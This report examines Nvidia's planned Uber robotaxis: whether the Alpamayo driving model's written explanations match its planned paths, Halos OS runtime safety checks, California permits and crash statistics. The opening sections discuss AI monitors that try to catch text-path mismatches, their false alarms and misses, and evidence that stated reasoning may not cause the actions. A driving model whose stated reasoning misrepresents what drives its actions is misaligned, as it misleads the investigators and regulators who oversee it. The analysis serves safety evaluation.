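The effect of curved roads casts doubt on another KAIST result. Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side named in its text in 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, which is no better than chance. But they measured left and right from the car's starting position, without adjusting for the road's curve. Alpamayo often describes small moves within a lane, which even a gentle bend could hide, so the true agreement is probably higher.

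The best monitor is not ready for use in a car. People had already removed the unreliable texts, which a robotaxi would have to do by itself. At the same false alarm rate on the road, a monitor checking ten plans a second would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but in a test with a smaller judge, it also cut the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 percent.

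Speed is another problem. The researchers did not time Claude Opus 5.5, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took almost four seconds per check. Jev 1.14, a specialized model, took about a tenth of a second and caught 23 mismatches but raised 22 false alarms.

Even a perfect monitor would miss an unsafe path that matches the car's stated reasoning. It could be a useful addition to safety checks that examine the path directly, but not replace them.

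### Nvidia's own score and the Uber cars

Nvidia's score of 0.85 for agreement between text and path isn't directly comparable to the 14 percent, because the two measure different things. Nvidia tested a much smaller model on its own clips, after training it to raise that score. The 14 percent is for a larger model on unusual German roads, with four actions to match. Fairer comparisons are the average match of 56 to 61 percent and the 74 percent that people found among reliable texts, though both are still lower than Nvidia's score.

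Nvidia's way of measuring agreement may also miss many mismatches. Yu and colleagues built a simpler monitor, without a language model, from Nvidia's published description. It rated 78 of the 100 reliable pairs as consistent, close to the 74 that people counted. But it caught only 9 of the 26 real mismatches, and 13 of its 22 alarms were false. An agreement score can be about right overall even when many individual judgments are wrong. Nvidia's actual software may do better than this reconstruction.

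High agreement between a model's text and its path wouldn't prove that the text influenced the path either. Nguyen and colleagues also tested ORION, a driving model whose text and actions usually agreed. When they replaced its text with the word "depicts" repeated, its planned path shortened by 0.85 meters on average, almost twice as much as when they used a real explanation for braking. ORION's text and actions probably agreed because both came from the same images.

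All of these tests used open models, not DRIVE AV, so they can't show how closely text and path will match in the Uber cars. More training could strengthen the link. When Foutter and colleagues rewarded their driving model for consistency, the share of fully consistent outputs on German roads rose to 61 percent, compared with 43 percent for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but the path error was about 4 percent higher. The AI model that graded the results had also labeled the training data for the reward, so the real improvement in consistency may be smaller.

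Until Nvidia publishes similar tests of DRIVE AV, an investigator should treat a robotaxi's written explanation as a clue to what the model detected, not as an account of what caused a crash. A better way to look for the cause is to rerun the model on the same scene, with the explanation changed or an object erased, and see whether the car would still have taken the same path. This would require Nvidia to keep the sensor data and the exact version of the software.

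## How Halos OS is meant to keep the driving model within safe limits

Nvidia relies on separate safety software that can overrule the driving model, because the model's written explanations can't prevent a collision. Much of that software is part of Halos OS, which also includes the underlying operating system.

Engineers usually verify a car's software by tracing each requirement to the code that carries it out. If the brakes have to engage at a certain distance, an engineer can find the code for that and test it. A driving model with billions of parameters has no such lines of code, so engineers can only test it on examples. Jensen Huang said in January that nobody can know such a model is perfectly safe "until you drive it forever", according to Rev's transcript of the talk, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*.

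Road testing alone would take years to show that a fleet meets a typical safety target. Most targets allow at most one fatality in 10 million to 100 million hours of driving, according to Topan, Anand and colleagues in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*. If a fleet averaged one fatality every *N* hours, its chance of driving *T* hours without one would be e^(−T/N), which falls to 5 percent when *T* is about 3*N*. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet meets the target would therefore take 30 million to 300 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need more than eight years to reach 30 million hours, and a major software update could restart the count.

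### Checking a learned driver with a simpler one

Engineers usually let the complex system drive while a simpler one monitors it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the standard version, the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a more capable one when there is danger. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor detects danger early enough and that the baseline controller can handle the situation from there, instead of proving that the capable controller is always safe.

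The check can be as simple as a minimum distance. Yu and colleagues give the example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. For a car that is following another vehicle, the minimum gap is:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and *ρ* is the car's response time. The car might accelerate at up to *a* before it responds, and it then brakes at *b* or harder. The vehicle ahead could brake at up to *B*.

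If the vehicle ahead has stopped, the last term is zero. For a car at 50 km/h (14 meters per second), with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, the gap is 7 + 0.25 + 22.5, or about 30 meters. The car has to respond before the gap gets any smaller.

Anyone can verify this calculation without understanding a neural network. The hard part is detecting the stopped vehicle and measuring the distance to it.

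The car also needs a fallback when the check rejects a plan. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one and leaves the driving model unchanged. Its developers report a 15 percent increase in task success. *AutoAgent0* (2026) plans a separate recovery maneuver and puts it through the same rule-based check as the original path. The maneuver needs this check because a swerve around a stopped van could put the car in front of a bus.

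### The three layers of Halos OS

Halos OS is the software foundation of Nvidia's wider Halos safety program, and Nvidia described its three in-car layers in June.

| Layer | Main contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Halos Core | The next generation of DriveOS, Nvidia's operating system for cars | Run programs reliably and contain faults |
| Halos SDK | Connections to the sensors and vehicle, a scheduler, error handling, a data recorder | Get the right data to each program on time |
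| Halos Applications | Rule-based safety functions, object detection, emergency braking, collision warnings | Limit what the car does |

Halos Core includes a hypervisor, which divides a computer into isolated compartments so that a crash in one program doesn't stop the braking software. The middle layer, called middleware, connects applications to the operating system and hardware. Its scheduler should keep safety checks running on time even when the AI model is using most of the processor.

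Nvidia says Halos Core complies with ASIL D, the strictest of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels. Engineers assign a level to each hazard based on how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily a driver could control it. Sudden loss of braking at speed would typically be ASIL D. For random hardware faults, the ASIL D target is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

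The certificates Nvidia has described in detail are for older products. In its safety report, Nvidia wrote that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had certified DriveOS 6.0 to ASIL D. The older Orin chip met ASIL D for design errors but only ASIL B for random faults. Nvidia now claims that Hyperion's redundant computers and sensors meet all ASIL D requirements. This is plausible because two chips can together meet a standard that neither meets alone, as long as no single fault can disable both.

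The top layer includes what Nvidia calls an "NCAP five-star active safety stack". New Car Assessment Programs, or NCAPs, publish star ratings for car buyers. They test how well a new model protects people in a crash and how well it avoids one, for example by braking automatically for a pedestrian. The programs rate cars rather than software, so Nvidia presumably means that its software can do what a five-star car needs.

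The Mercedes CLA earned a top rating, and Nvidia credits the car's active safety features with part of the score. The rating is good evidence that the CLA's emergency braking works in the tested situations. But the tests are designed for cars with a human driver, and they cover a short list of staged encounters rather than full trips through a city like Los Angeles.

### A stopped van in the lane

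Nvidia has described parts of what should happen if the driving model plans a path into a delivery van stopped in the lane, though mostly for the CLA. It says DRIVE AV has two "stacks", or complete sets of driving software, one certified for safety and one built around Alpamayo. Nvidia advertises this design for cars up to Level 4, so the Uber cars will probably have both stacks.

| Step | What Nvidia has described | What Nvidia does not appear to have published |
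|---|---|---|
| Plan | The AI stack plans a path while a classical stack runs beside it | Which sensors each stack uses in the Uber cars |
| Check | A "policy and safety evaluator" chooses which stack drives | How it measures confidence, and whether it checks the path for collisions |
| Overrule | The classical stack takes control | How long the switch takes, and when the AI stack may resume |
| Emergency | Automatic braking or evasive steering prevents a crash | Whether this can overrule both stacks |
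| Safe stop | A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition | Where the car stops, and who or what lets it continue |

If the evaluator rejects the path early, the classical stack can slow down and wait behind the van, or drive around it. Passengers might not notice the switch. If the evaluator is late or makes the wrong choice, emergency braking is the last protection.

The time between these two outcomes is short. In the earlier example, a car that brakes firmly at 5 meters per second squared has to respond 30 meters from the van. If it brakes at 8, close to the limit on a dry road, it can wait until about 21 meters. The car covers those roughly 9 meters in about 0.6 seconds, or six planning cycles.

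In Rev's transcript, Huang says the evaluator keeps Alpamayo in control if the evaluator is "very confident" that the model can drive safely, and otherwise switches to the classical stack. He doesn't explain there how the evaluator would catch a mistake when Alpamayo is confident but wrong, as neural networks can be. If Alpamayo hasn't detected the van, its output may show no sign of doubt because the road appears clear. The evaluator would then need independent evidence of the van, most likely from the classical stack.

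Spyrosoft's *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, a software company's blog post, describes a more reassuring design in which both stacks propose paths and an arbiter picks the safer and more comfortable one, within a mathematical limit called the Safety Force Field. That design would catch the error if the classical stack had detected the van. Nvidia does not appear to have confirmed that the Uber cars will work this way.

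How a driverless car would make a safe stop is also unclear. In Nvidia's safety report, a car that meets sudden heavy rain hands control to the driver, and comes to a safe stop if the danger is significant. A driverless car has no driver to take over. Stopping behind a van is easy, but leaving the middle lane of a freeway takes several lane changes, possibly just after the car has stopped relying on its main driving model.

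### What the standards cover

Three international standards deal with different reasons the car might hit the van.

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory error corrupts the van's position |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that occur although nothing has broken | Low sun hides the van from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The training data had too few vans with open rear doors |

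ISO 26262, the source of the ASIL levels, works best when engineers can specify exactly what a part should do and then look for ways it could fail. ISO 21448 is often called SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality", and also covers foreseeable misuse. No sensor detects everything, so a company has to show that dangerous misses are rare enough.

ISO/PAS 8800, the newest of the three, extends safety work to the data and methods that engineers use to train and test a model. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

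These standards mostly cover how a company should manage risks and what evidence it should collect. They don't include a driving test. Topan and colleagues report that TÜV Rheinland, another German testing company, assessed Nvidia's Level 4 system on Hyperion 10 against all three. The assessment covered Nvidia's plans for managing safety and its testing strategy. It is decent evidence that Nvidia has a serious plan, but TÜV Rheinland did not certify that the car drives safely.

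### The Inspection Lab

Nvidia also runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which checks whether other companies have safely combined their products with Nvidia's. Early members included the chipmaker onsemi and the car-parts supplier Continental. Ten more companies joined in March 2026: AEye, Flex, Gatik, Hesai, Lucid, MIRA, PlusAI, Qt Group, Saphira and Valeo. They include lidar makers, developers of self-driving trucks and one carmaker. Joining doesn't mean a company's product has passed an inspection, and Nvidia announced no results.

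The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US organization, accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies. ANAB assessed the lab's competence to carry out inspections and did not assess the safety of any car. The accreditation covers inspections for cybersecurity and for compliance with the three vehicle standards and several United Nations vehicle regulations. According to Nvidia, the lab's program was the first in the world that ANAB accredited for the functional safety of AI.

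Nvidia has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the platform its partners are building on. ISO/IEC 17020 allows in-house inspection bodies, with safeguards to keep inspection separate from other work. Nvidia says in *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the lab's reports and certificates are meant to support independent certification. Thomas Steffens, who heads a certification body at TÜV Rheinland, also described the reports as support for that body's work. The lab could help catch integration errors, such as a sensor that doesn't report its own failure correctly, but an outside body still needs to judge the whole car.

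### What certification and braking leave out

Huang said in January that every line of code in the CLA's system was "safety certified". But Alpamayo's driving behavior comes mostly from its parameters, not from lines of code. If the model plans a bad turn, a certified operating system will pass the plan along on time and without errors. The hypervisor keeps a crashed program from affecting others, but a program that is running normally can still plan a bad turn.

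Emergency braking is for imminent collisions, and a robotaxi that turns the wrong way into an empty one-way street has nothing to brake for yet. A robotaxi that has stopped in the way of a fire engine needs to move, perhaps across a line it would normally stay behind, so a safeguard that keeps it stopped makes the problem worse.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* also criticizes existing safety filters for dealing mainly with collisions, road boundaries and local maneuvers. Its check tests whether a command would still let the vehicle complete its mission and stay out of restricted areas. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) tests a monitor that compares the planned path with the navigation instruction, which could catch some wrong turns.

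Engineers can therefore add checks for more kinds of mistakes, but someone has to anticipate each mistake and write a rule for it, and each check needs a fallback that works outside a simulator. The fallback planner in *Causal Scene Narration* gets the exact positions of other road users from the simulation software, while a real car has to work them out from its sensors.

### When the checker is wrong

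Nvidia's classical stack may share some of Alpamayo's blind spots. The driving software described in Nvidia's safety report runs more than 20 neural networks at once, alongside conventional methods. If the classical stack in the Uber cars is similar, its rules will depend on what its neural networks detect. An oddly shaped vehicle could confuse both stacks, especially if Nvidia trained them on similar recordings.

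Suppose the driving model misses one stopped vehicle in 10,000 and the checker misses one in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same vehicle one time in a million. But if the checker misses half of the vehicles that the model misses, the rate is one in 20,000. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* is especially prone to shared mistakes because it relies on the driving model for information about the scene. Radar and lidar should make such mistakes less likely, as long as the checker uses them independently.

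A checker can also stop the car unnecessarily. Making it more sensitive catches more real dangers but usually causes more false alarms. For driver assistance, Topan and colleagues give an example target of one false emergency braking at high speed per 10,000 hours. At that rate, someone who drives an hour a day would experience one about every 27 years. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would average one a day, each with some risk of a rear-end collision.

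A less obvious drawback of switching stacks is that the simpler classical stack will often take over in the unusual situations that Nvidia built Alpamayo to handle, because those are often where the evaluator has low confidence in Alpamayo. In a CLA, the driver can help, but in a driverless car the classical stack has to handle those situations at least well enough to stop somewhere safe. It therefore can't be much simpler than a full driving system, which may be why it took Nvidia six or seven years to build, according to Huang.

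### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's engineers accept much of this criticism. Topan and colleagues call traditional safety methods "necessary but no longer sufficient" for AI-based cars. They propose setting a maximum failure rate for each hazard and combining simulation, road tests and data from cars in service to show that the system stays within these limits.

They also warn that a good average safety record can hide a high risk to one group. They cite an example from Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher, of a car that is safer than human drivers overall but has most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Road workers could reasonably object to that car even if total deaths fell. A blind spot shared by both stacks could produce this pattern.

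If a system performs badly at certain junctions, the engineers suggest improving it or limiting where it operates, for instance by asking the driver to take over. A driverless taxi would have to avoid those junctions or fix the problem, and avoiding many of them would make for poor service.

Nvidia developed the testing procedures for its newer Halos SAFE framework with TÜV Rheinland and the engineering companies dSpace and IVEX, according to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*. The framework is meant to let regulators trace each piece of safety evidence to specific tests. That evidence could resolve many of the open questions about the evaluator, but Nvidia does not appear to have published how often the evaluator switches stacks, how often it does so needlessly, or how often it leaves Alpamayo in control when it should not.

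## Permits and proof of safety

Regulators in California will ask for safety evidence that Nvidia has not published. Before Uber can charge passengers for rides in these cars in Los Angeles or San Francisco, the company responsible for the cars needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and whether the company may charge them. In the DMV's latest lists, from October and November 2026, Nvidia has only the first of the three DMV permits.

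### The three DMV permits

The California DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. Some took effect immediately and others over the following months. The agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three steps that every company must take in order.

| DMV permit | What it allows | Testing needed first |
|---|---|---|
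| Testing with a driver | Tests on any public road in the state, with a safety driver | None listed |
| Driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel, in approved places and conditions | 50,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Deployment | Use beyond testing, in approved places and conditions | 50,000 more miles without one |

The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the car's hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review it, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Nvidia's work with TÜV Rheinland should help with the safety case.

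The mileage is easy to reach, since twenty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 25 days. Developing software that a company trusts enough to remove the driver takes much longer. Nuro says it received its driverless testing permit for the Uber program in April 2026, though some press accounts give a slightly later date. It did not begin driverless tests on public roads until late November.

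Once a company has a permit, the new rules also require it to answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds. If local officials close off an area during an emergency, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Police can report a driverless car's traffic violations to its manufacturer, and the DMV can limit how many cars a company runs, how fast they go, and where and in what weather they drive.

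A separate state law adds fines from 2028, the year the Uber and Nvidia cars are supposed to be driverless. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. A car that stops safely could therefore still incur a fine if it can't move out of their way.

### Carrying passengers and charging them

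The DMV's new rules left the CPUC's requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes its four programs. "Drivered" means a safety driver is in the car.

| CPUC program | Safety driver | Fares | DMV permit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | Testing with a driver |
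| Driverless pilot | No | No | Driverless testing |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | Deployment |

The third row shows a problem for the Uber and Nvidia schedule. The companies plan to launch with an operator in the car, but to charge for those rides in California, they need a DMV deployment permit. Under the new rules, a company can get that permit only after its cars have driven 50,000 miles without a driver.

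A company also needs some experience on California roads before it carries passengers. A 2020 CPUC decision requires cars to have at least 30 days of permitted driverless operation before they can be used in the driverless pilot. In September 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed keeping a 30-day requirement for new companies but not imposing it again when an existing company expands its area or hours. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) would also let driverless pilots serve airports that agree. At the time, only the driverless deployment program allowed airport service. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commission approves it, and the earliest it could vote was October 8.

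Ownership of the cars could also complicate permitting. A robotaxi operator in California needs a charter-party permit, the kind the state issues to limousine companies, and must own or lease the cars it uses under that permit. The commission has made exceptions for cars that belong to an operator's parent company. Uber and Nvidia have not said who will own their fleet. If Nvidia held the permit and an investor owned the cars, Nvidia would probably have to lease them.

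The rules for partnerships may also change. In August 2025 the California Public Utilities Commission opened a review that covers partnerships between robotaxi operators and other regulated passenger carriers (CPUC, 2025). Uber's whole robotaxi business depends on such partnerships.

### How long earlier applicants took

A permit for a pilot with a driver can come quickly. Nuro applied on April 9, 2026, and the expiry date on CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2026) suggests that the three-year permit began around May 7, four weeks later.

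Permission to charge for driverless rides takes much longer, because commission staff must review the application before the commissioners vote on it. Only Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had applied by late February 2026, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. Waymo had also filed later requests to expand.

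| Request | Filed | Approved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, first permit | November 5, 2021 | June 2, 2022 | 7 months |
| Waymo, first permit | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 8 months |
| Waymo, expansion | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 6 weeks |
| Waymo, expansion | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 8 weeks |
| Waymo, expansion and new vehicle | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 6.5 months |

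The last approval covers the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The DMV had approved the same areas the year before, so the time the two reviews take can add up.

A company can lose its permits much faster. In August 2023, the CPUC let Cruise expand its paid driverless service. That October, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits the same month. A DMV suspension automatically suspends the matching CPUC permit.

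If the Uber and Nvidia service opens in Los Angeles in June 2027 and its operators leave at the end of December, a review of seven or eight months would require the companies to apply for paid driverless service in about May 2027, before the first passenger had taken a ride. They would also need the DMV deployment permit by about then.

### What Nvidia and its partners hold

The California DMV updated its list of companies testing with a driver on October 23, 2026, and its other two lists on November 5.

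| Company | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No |
| Uber | No | No | No |
| Mercedes-Benz | Yes | No | Freeways and highways, by day, up to 40 mph |
| Nuro | Yes | Two Silicon Valley counties, up to 45 mph | Same counties, 25–35 mph |
| Waymo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zoox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An older DMV list shows that Nvidia had the same permit in March 2025, so its legal position in California has not advanced since the Uber plan began. Lucid and Stellantis are not on any of the lists, though a carmaker doesn't need a permit if the developer of the driving software has one.

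The Mercedes-Benz deployment permit probably isn't useful for robotaxis. It was issued for the company's Level 3 system for slow freeway traffic, and it doesn't cover city streets or driving at night. Nuro's deployment permit also predates its Lucid robotaxi. The permit's low speed limit suits the small delivery vehicles Nuro used to run, so Nuro will probably need the DMV to amend it before the paid launch planned for early 2027.

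Nvidia would need three more approvals to charge for rides in the first half of 2027: a driverless testing permit, a deployment permit and a place in one of the CPUC's deployment programs. If it received the driverless testing permit today and then took as long as Nuro did to start driverless tests, they would begin in July, after the deadline. A paid launch on time therefore looks unlikely unless Nvidia works with a partner that has more permits.

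Free rides are much more realistic. Nvidia already has the DMV permit for a drivered pilot, and the CPUC permit took Nuro about a month. Nvidia could probably carry its first passengers by spring if the software and the cars were ready. Uber could reasonably say it had launched, but it would earn no fares, and strangers may not share a ride in a drivered pilot (CPUC, 2022).

Companies can also charge for rides in cars with Level 2 systems without any of these permits, because California defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring. An Uber driver can already charge for a ride in a Mercedes CLA with Nvidia's driver assistance switched on. Tesla has run a paid service in the Bay Area on this basis since 2025, with an employee at the wheel. Uber and Nvidia could do this too, but it would be an ordinary taxi service with good driver assistance,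 and the CPUC's current review also covers driver-assistance systems.

Uber has a poor history with these permits. In December 2016 it put self-driving cars on San Francisco streets without them, and the DMV made it remove the cars about a week later (Maxwell, 2026, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*). Uber moved its tests to Arizona, where in 2018 one of its cars killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. The safety operator had been watching a television show on her phone. Uber now leaves the driving software to partners, but the crash is still a good reason not to assume that a car with an operator is safe.

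### Federal rules

The US government doesn't license driving software the way California does. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate problems and order a recall. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

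The standards mostly assume a human driver, so a car without a steering wheel needs an exemption. In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox became the first to get one that allows paid rides (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). It is limited to 2,500 cars a year. An S-Class has a steering wheel and pedals, so Uber and Nvidia shouldn't need an exemption for it.

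This means no federal agency has to approve Nvidia's software before the launch. Federal rules also offer passengers little assurance about how well a new robotaxi drives, since the main federal powers apply after something has gone wrong.

### Germany, Australia and Japan

Uber and Nvidia have not named any cities abroad, but Munich and Tokyo are reasonable guesses because Uber plans robotaxi programs in both with other software developers.

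Germany has allowed Level 4 cars on public roads since 2021. The federal motor transport authority has to approve the vehicle, and the state government has to approve the area where it will operate. A qualified technical supervisor must be available to switch the car off or approve a maneuver remotely. An operator that also has a passenger transport license may charge fares. A California permit doesn't count toward German approval, so Nvidia would have to start the process from scratch.

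In Japan, a 2023 change to the Road Traffic Act allows driverless services with permission from the prefecture's public safety commission. The transport ministry approves the vehicle. The first such service was a small cart in the town of Eiheiji that followed a fixed route at low speed, a much simpler task than driving a taxi in central Tokyo.

Australia is the hardest of the three. Its road laws assume a human driver, and companies have mostly relied on state permits for trials. In 2025, the federal and state governments were still preparing a national law that would make a company responsible for an automated driving system. Until that law takes effect, an ordinary paid driverless service in Sydney or Melbourne would need special permission.

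California, Germany and Japan therefore have a legal route to paid driverless rides, while Australia had only trials when its governments last set out their plans. Even in California, though, Waymo was the only company charging for driverless rides in August 2026, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe

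A company can satisfy all these regulators without proving that its cars are safer than human drivers. Traffic deaths are so rare that proving this would take an enormous amount of driving.

The earlier calculation for fatality targets in hours also works in miles. After *n* miles without a death, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate per mile is below:

λ = 3/n

NHTSA put the US rate at 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles for 2023 and estimated 1.20 for 2024. Showing that a robotaxi is at least as safe as the 2023 average would take 3 ÷ 0.0000000126, or about 240 million, miles without a death. The required distance grows as the US death rate falls. It would be 250 million miles at the 2024 rate and roughly 270 million at the early estimates for 2025, which were about 1.1.

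Even one death makes the test much longer, whoever was at fault.

| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to match 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 646 million |

A safe robotaxi could easily fail the shortest version of the test, which is to drive 250 million miles without a death. A robotaxi twice as safe as the average driver would be involved in 1.5 deaths on average over that distance, and its chance of having none is e^(−1.5), or 22 percent. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need almost seven years to cover the distance.

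Companies can compare robotaxis with human drivers sooner by counting injury crashes, which are about 40 times as common as deaths. US police report roughly 50 injury crashes per 100 million miles. Six million miles without one would be enough to show that robotaxis at least match that rate. No large fleet will manage this, since other drivers will hit its cars, but a company can still compare rates. Average drivers would have about 12 injury crashes over 24 million miles. If robotaxis had six, the upper limit on the number expected at their true rate would be 11.8, just below the human figure.

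Most injury crashes are minor, however, so a car could have fewer bumps at junctions than a human driver and still cause a rare, deadly crash on a freeway. Serious injuries are a useful compromise because they are more like fatal injuries than minor ones are, but happen much more often than fatal ones.

California's requirement of 50,000 driverless miles is very small compared with these numbers. A human driver would average one injury crash in 40 such tests. If a robotaxi completed the distance without an injury crash, its injury crash rate could still be up to 120 times the human average, at 95 percent confidence. The test can reveal obviously bad software, but the DMV relies on the safety case to rule out less obvious problems.

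### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is the only robotaxi company in the United States with enough driverless miles for a serious comparison with human drivers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human driving in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
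|---|---|
| Injuries to pedestrians | 92% |
| Injuries to cyclists | 82% |
| Injuries to motorcyclists | 82% |
| Injuries in collisions between vehicles at junctions | 96% |
| Serious injury or death, all crashes | 85% |

The last figure has a wide 95 percent confidence range, 39 to 99 percent, because there were few serious crashes. Even the bottom of that range would be a large improvement. Waymo later published results for 127 million miles, up to September 2025, with about 90 percent fewer serious crashes.

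Waymo's safety results depend heavily on which human drivers its cars are compared with. The US average includes rural highways, where people die more often, so it would be a poor match for a taxi in San Francisco. Waymo's researchers used crash records from the counties where its cars drive, adjusted them for the parts of each city where the cars spend most time, and left out freeways. They also raised the human injury figures to account for crashes not reported to the police. That adjustment is reasonable, but it makes Waymo look better, and its size is open to dispute.

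Waymo's employees did the research, and the company chooses where and in what weather its cars drive. The human drivers used for comparison include drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars with poor brakes. Sober professionals in new cars would be a tougher benchmark, and arguably a fairer one for a taxi service.

These objections probably can't explain a reduction of 80 or 90 percent. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims, which depend on who was at fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than human drivers. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is therefore strong.

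There is still too little data for a useful comparison of deaths, since average US drivers would have had only about 1.5 in 127 million miles. A count of deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars can also include crashes that another driver caused, which are almost no evidence of how the Waymo cars drive. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died.

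Injury statistics can also miss dangerous behavior. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December to correct the software. In January 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked SUV and that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo issued the May recall after one of its cars drove into the flooded road in San Antonio.

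A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, so it is less disruptive than it sounds. But all the cars in the fleet run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake until the company fixes it.

### Tesla's reported crashes

Tesla's record is much shorter and harder to interpret. The company began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee supervising in nearly every car. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA. The news site Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by then, or about one crash per 57,000 miles.

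This rate can't be compared directly with human drivers' rate of injury crashes. Federal reports include minor contacts that a human driver would never report to the police, and some crashes were probably another driver's fault. Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential, so outsiders couldn't separate these crashes from the rest. Still, the rate is high for cars with a supervisor aboard, and it doesn't support the idea that they were ready to drive alone in early 2026.

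In October 2025, NHTSA also opened an investigation into the version of Tesla's software that private owners use. It covered about 2.9 million cars and followed reports that some had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes.

Tesla's experience is relevant to Nvidia because both companies are trying to turn driver assistance into a robotaxi. Tesla's customers had driven billions of supervised miles before the Austin launch, far more than Mercedes-Benz customers have driven with Nvidia's system. Tesla's launch still had problems, so it would be surprising if Nvidia avoided them with fewer miles.

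### The evidence for Nvidia's software

Nvidia does not appear to have published any crash rate for DRIVE AV without a human driver. It could not have legally measured one in California, where it has no permit to test without a safety driver. The CLA's record comes from cars with attentive drivers, and the simulator results come from open models in a few hours of reconstructed traffic.

All the companies with California testing permits together drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Even if Nvidia had driven all of those miles, it would have well under half of the 24 million in the injury example, and safety drivers would have been there to prevent crashes.

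A fleet of 100 cars in Los Angeles, each driving 100 miles a day, would take more than six years to cover 24 million miles. Fleets of that size in all 28 cities would together take less than three months. Uber and Nvidia will therefore have to remove the operators in the first cities long before they have enough crash data to tell whether that is safe, and rely instead on the safety case, simulation and the record of takeovers.

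Outsiders may learn more from the DMV than from either company. Its new rules require data on miles driven, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, all of which accumulate quickly enough to be informative within months.

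## How the cars would work on Uber's network, and who pays

Even with every permit, Uber and Nvidia would need someone to buy the cars, charge and clean them, and help them when they get stuck. Ordinary Uber drivers do all of this, usually with their own cars. Uber's deals with other robotaxi developers suggest who might do these jobs in the 28-city plan.

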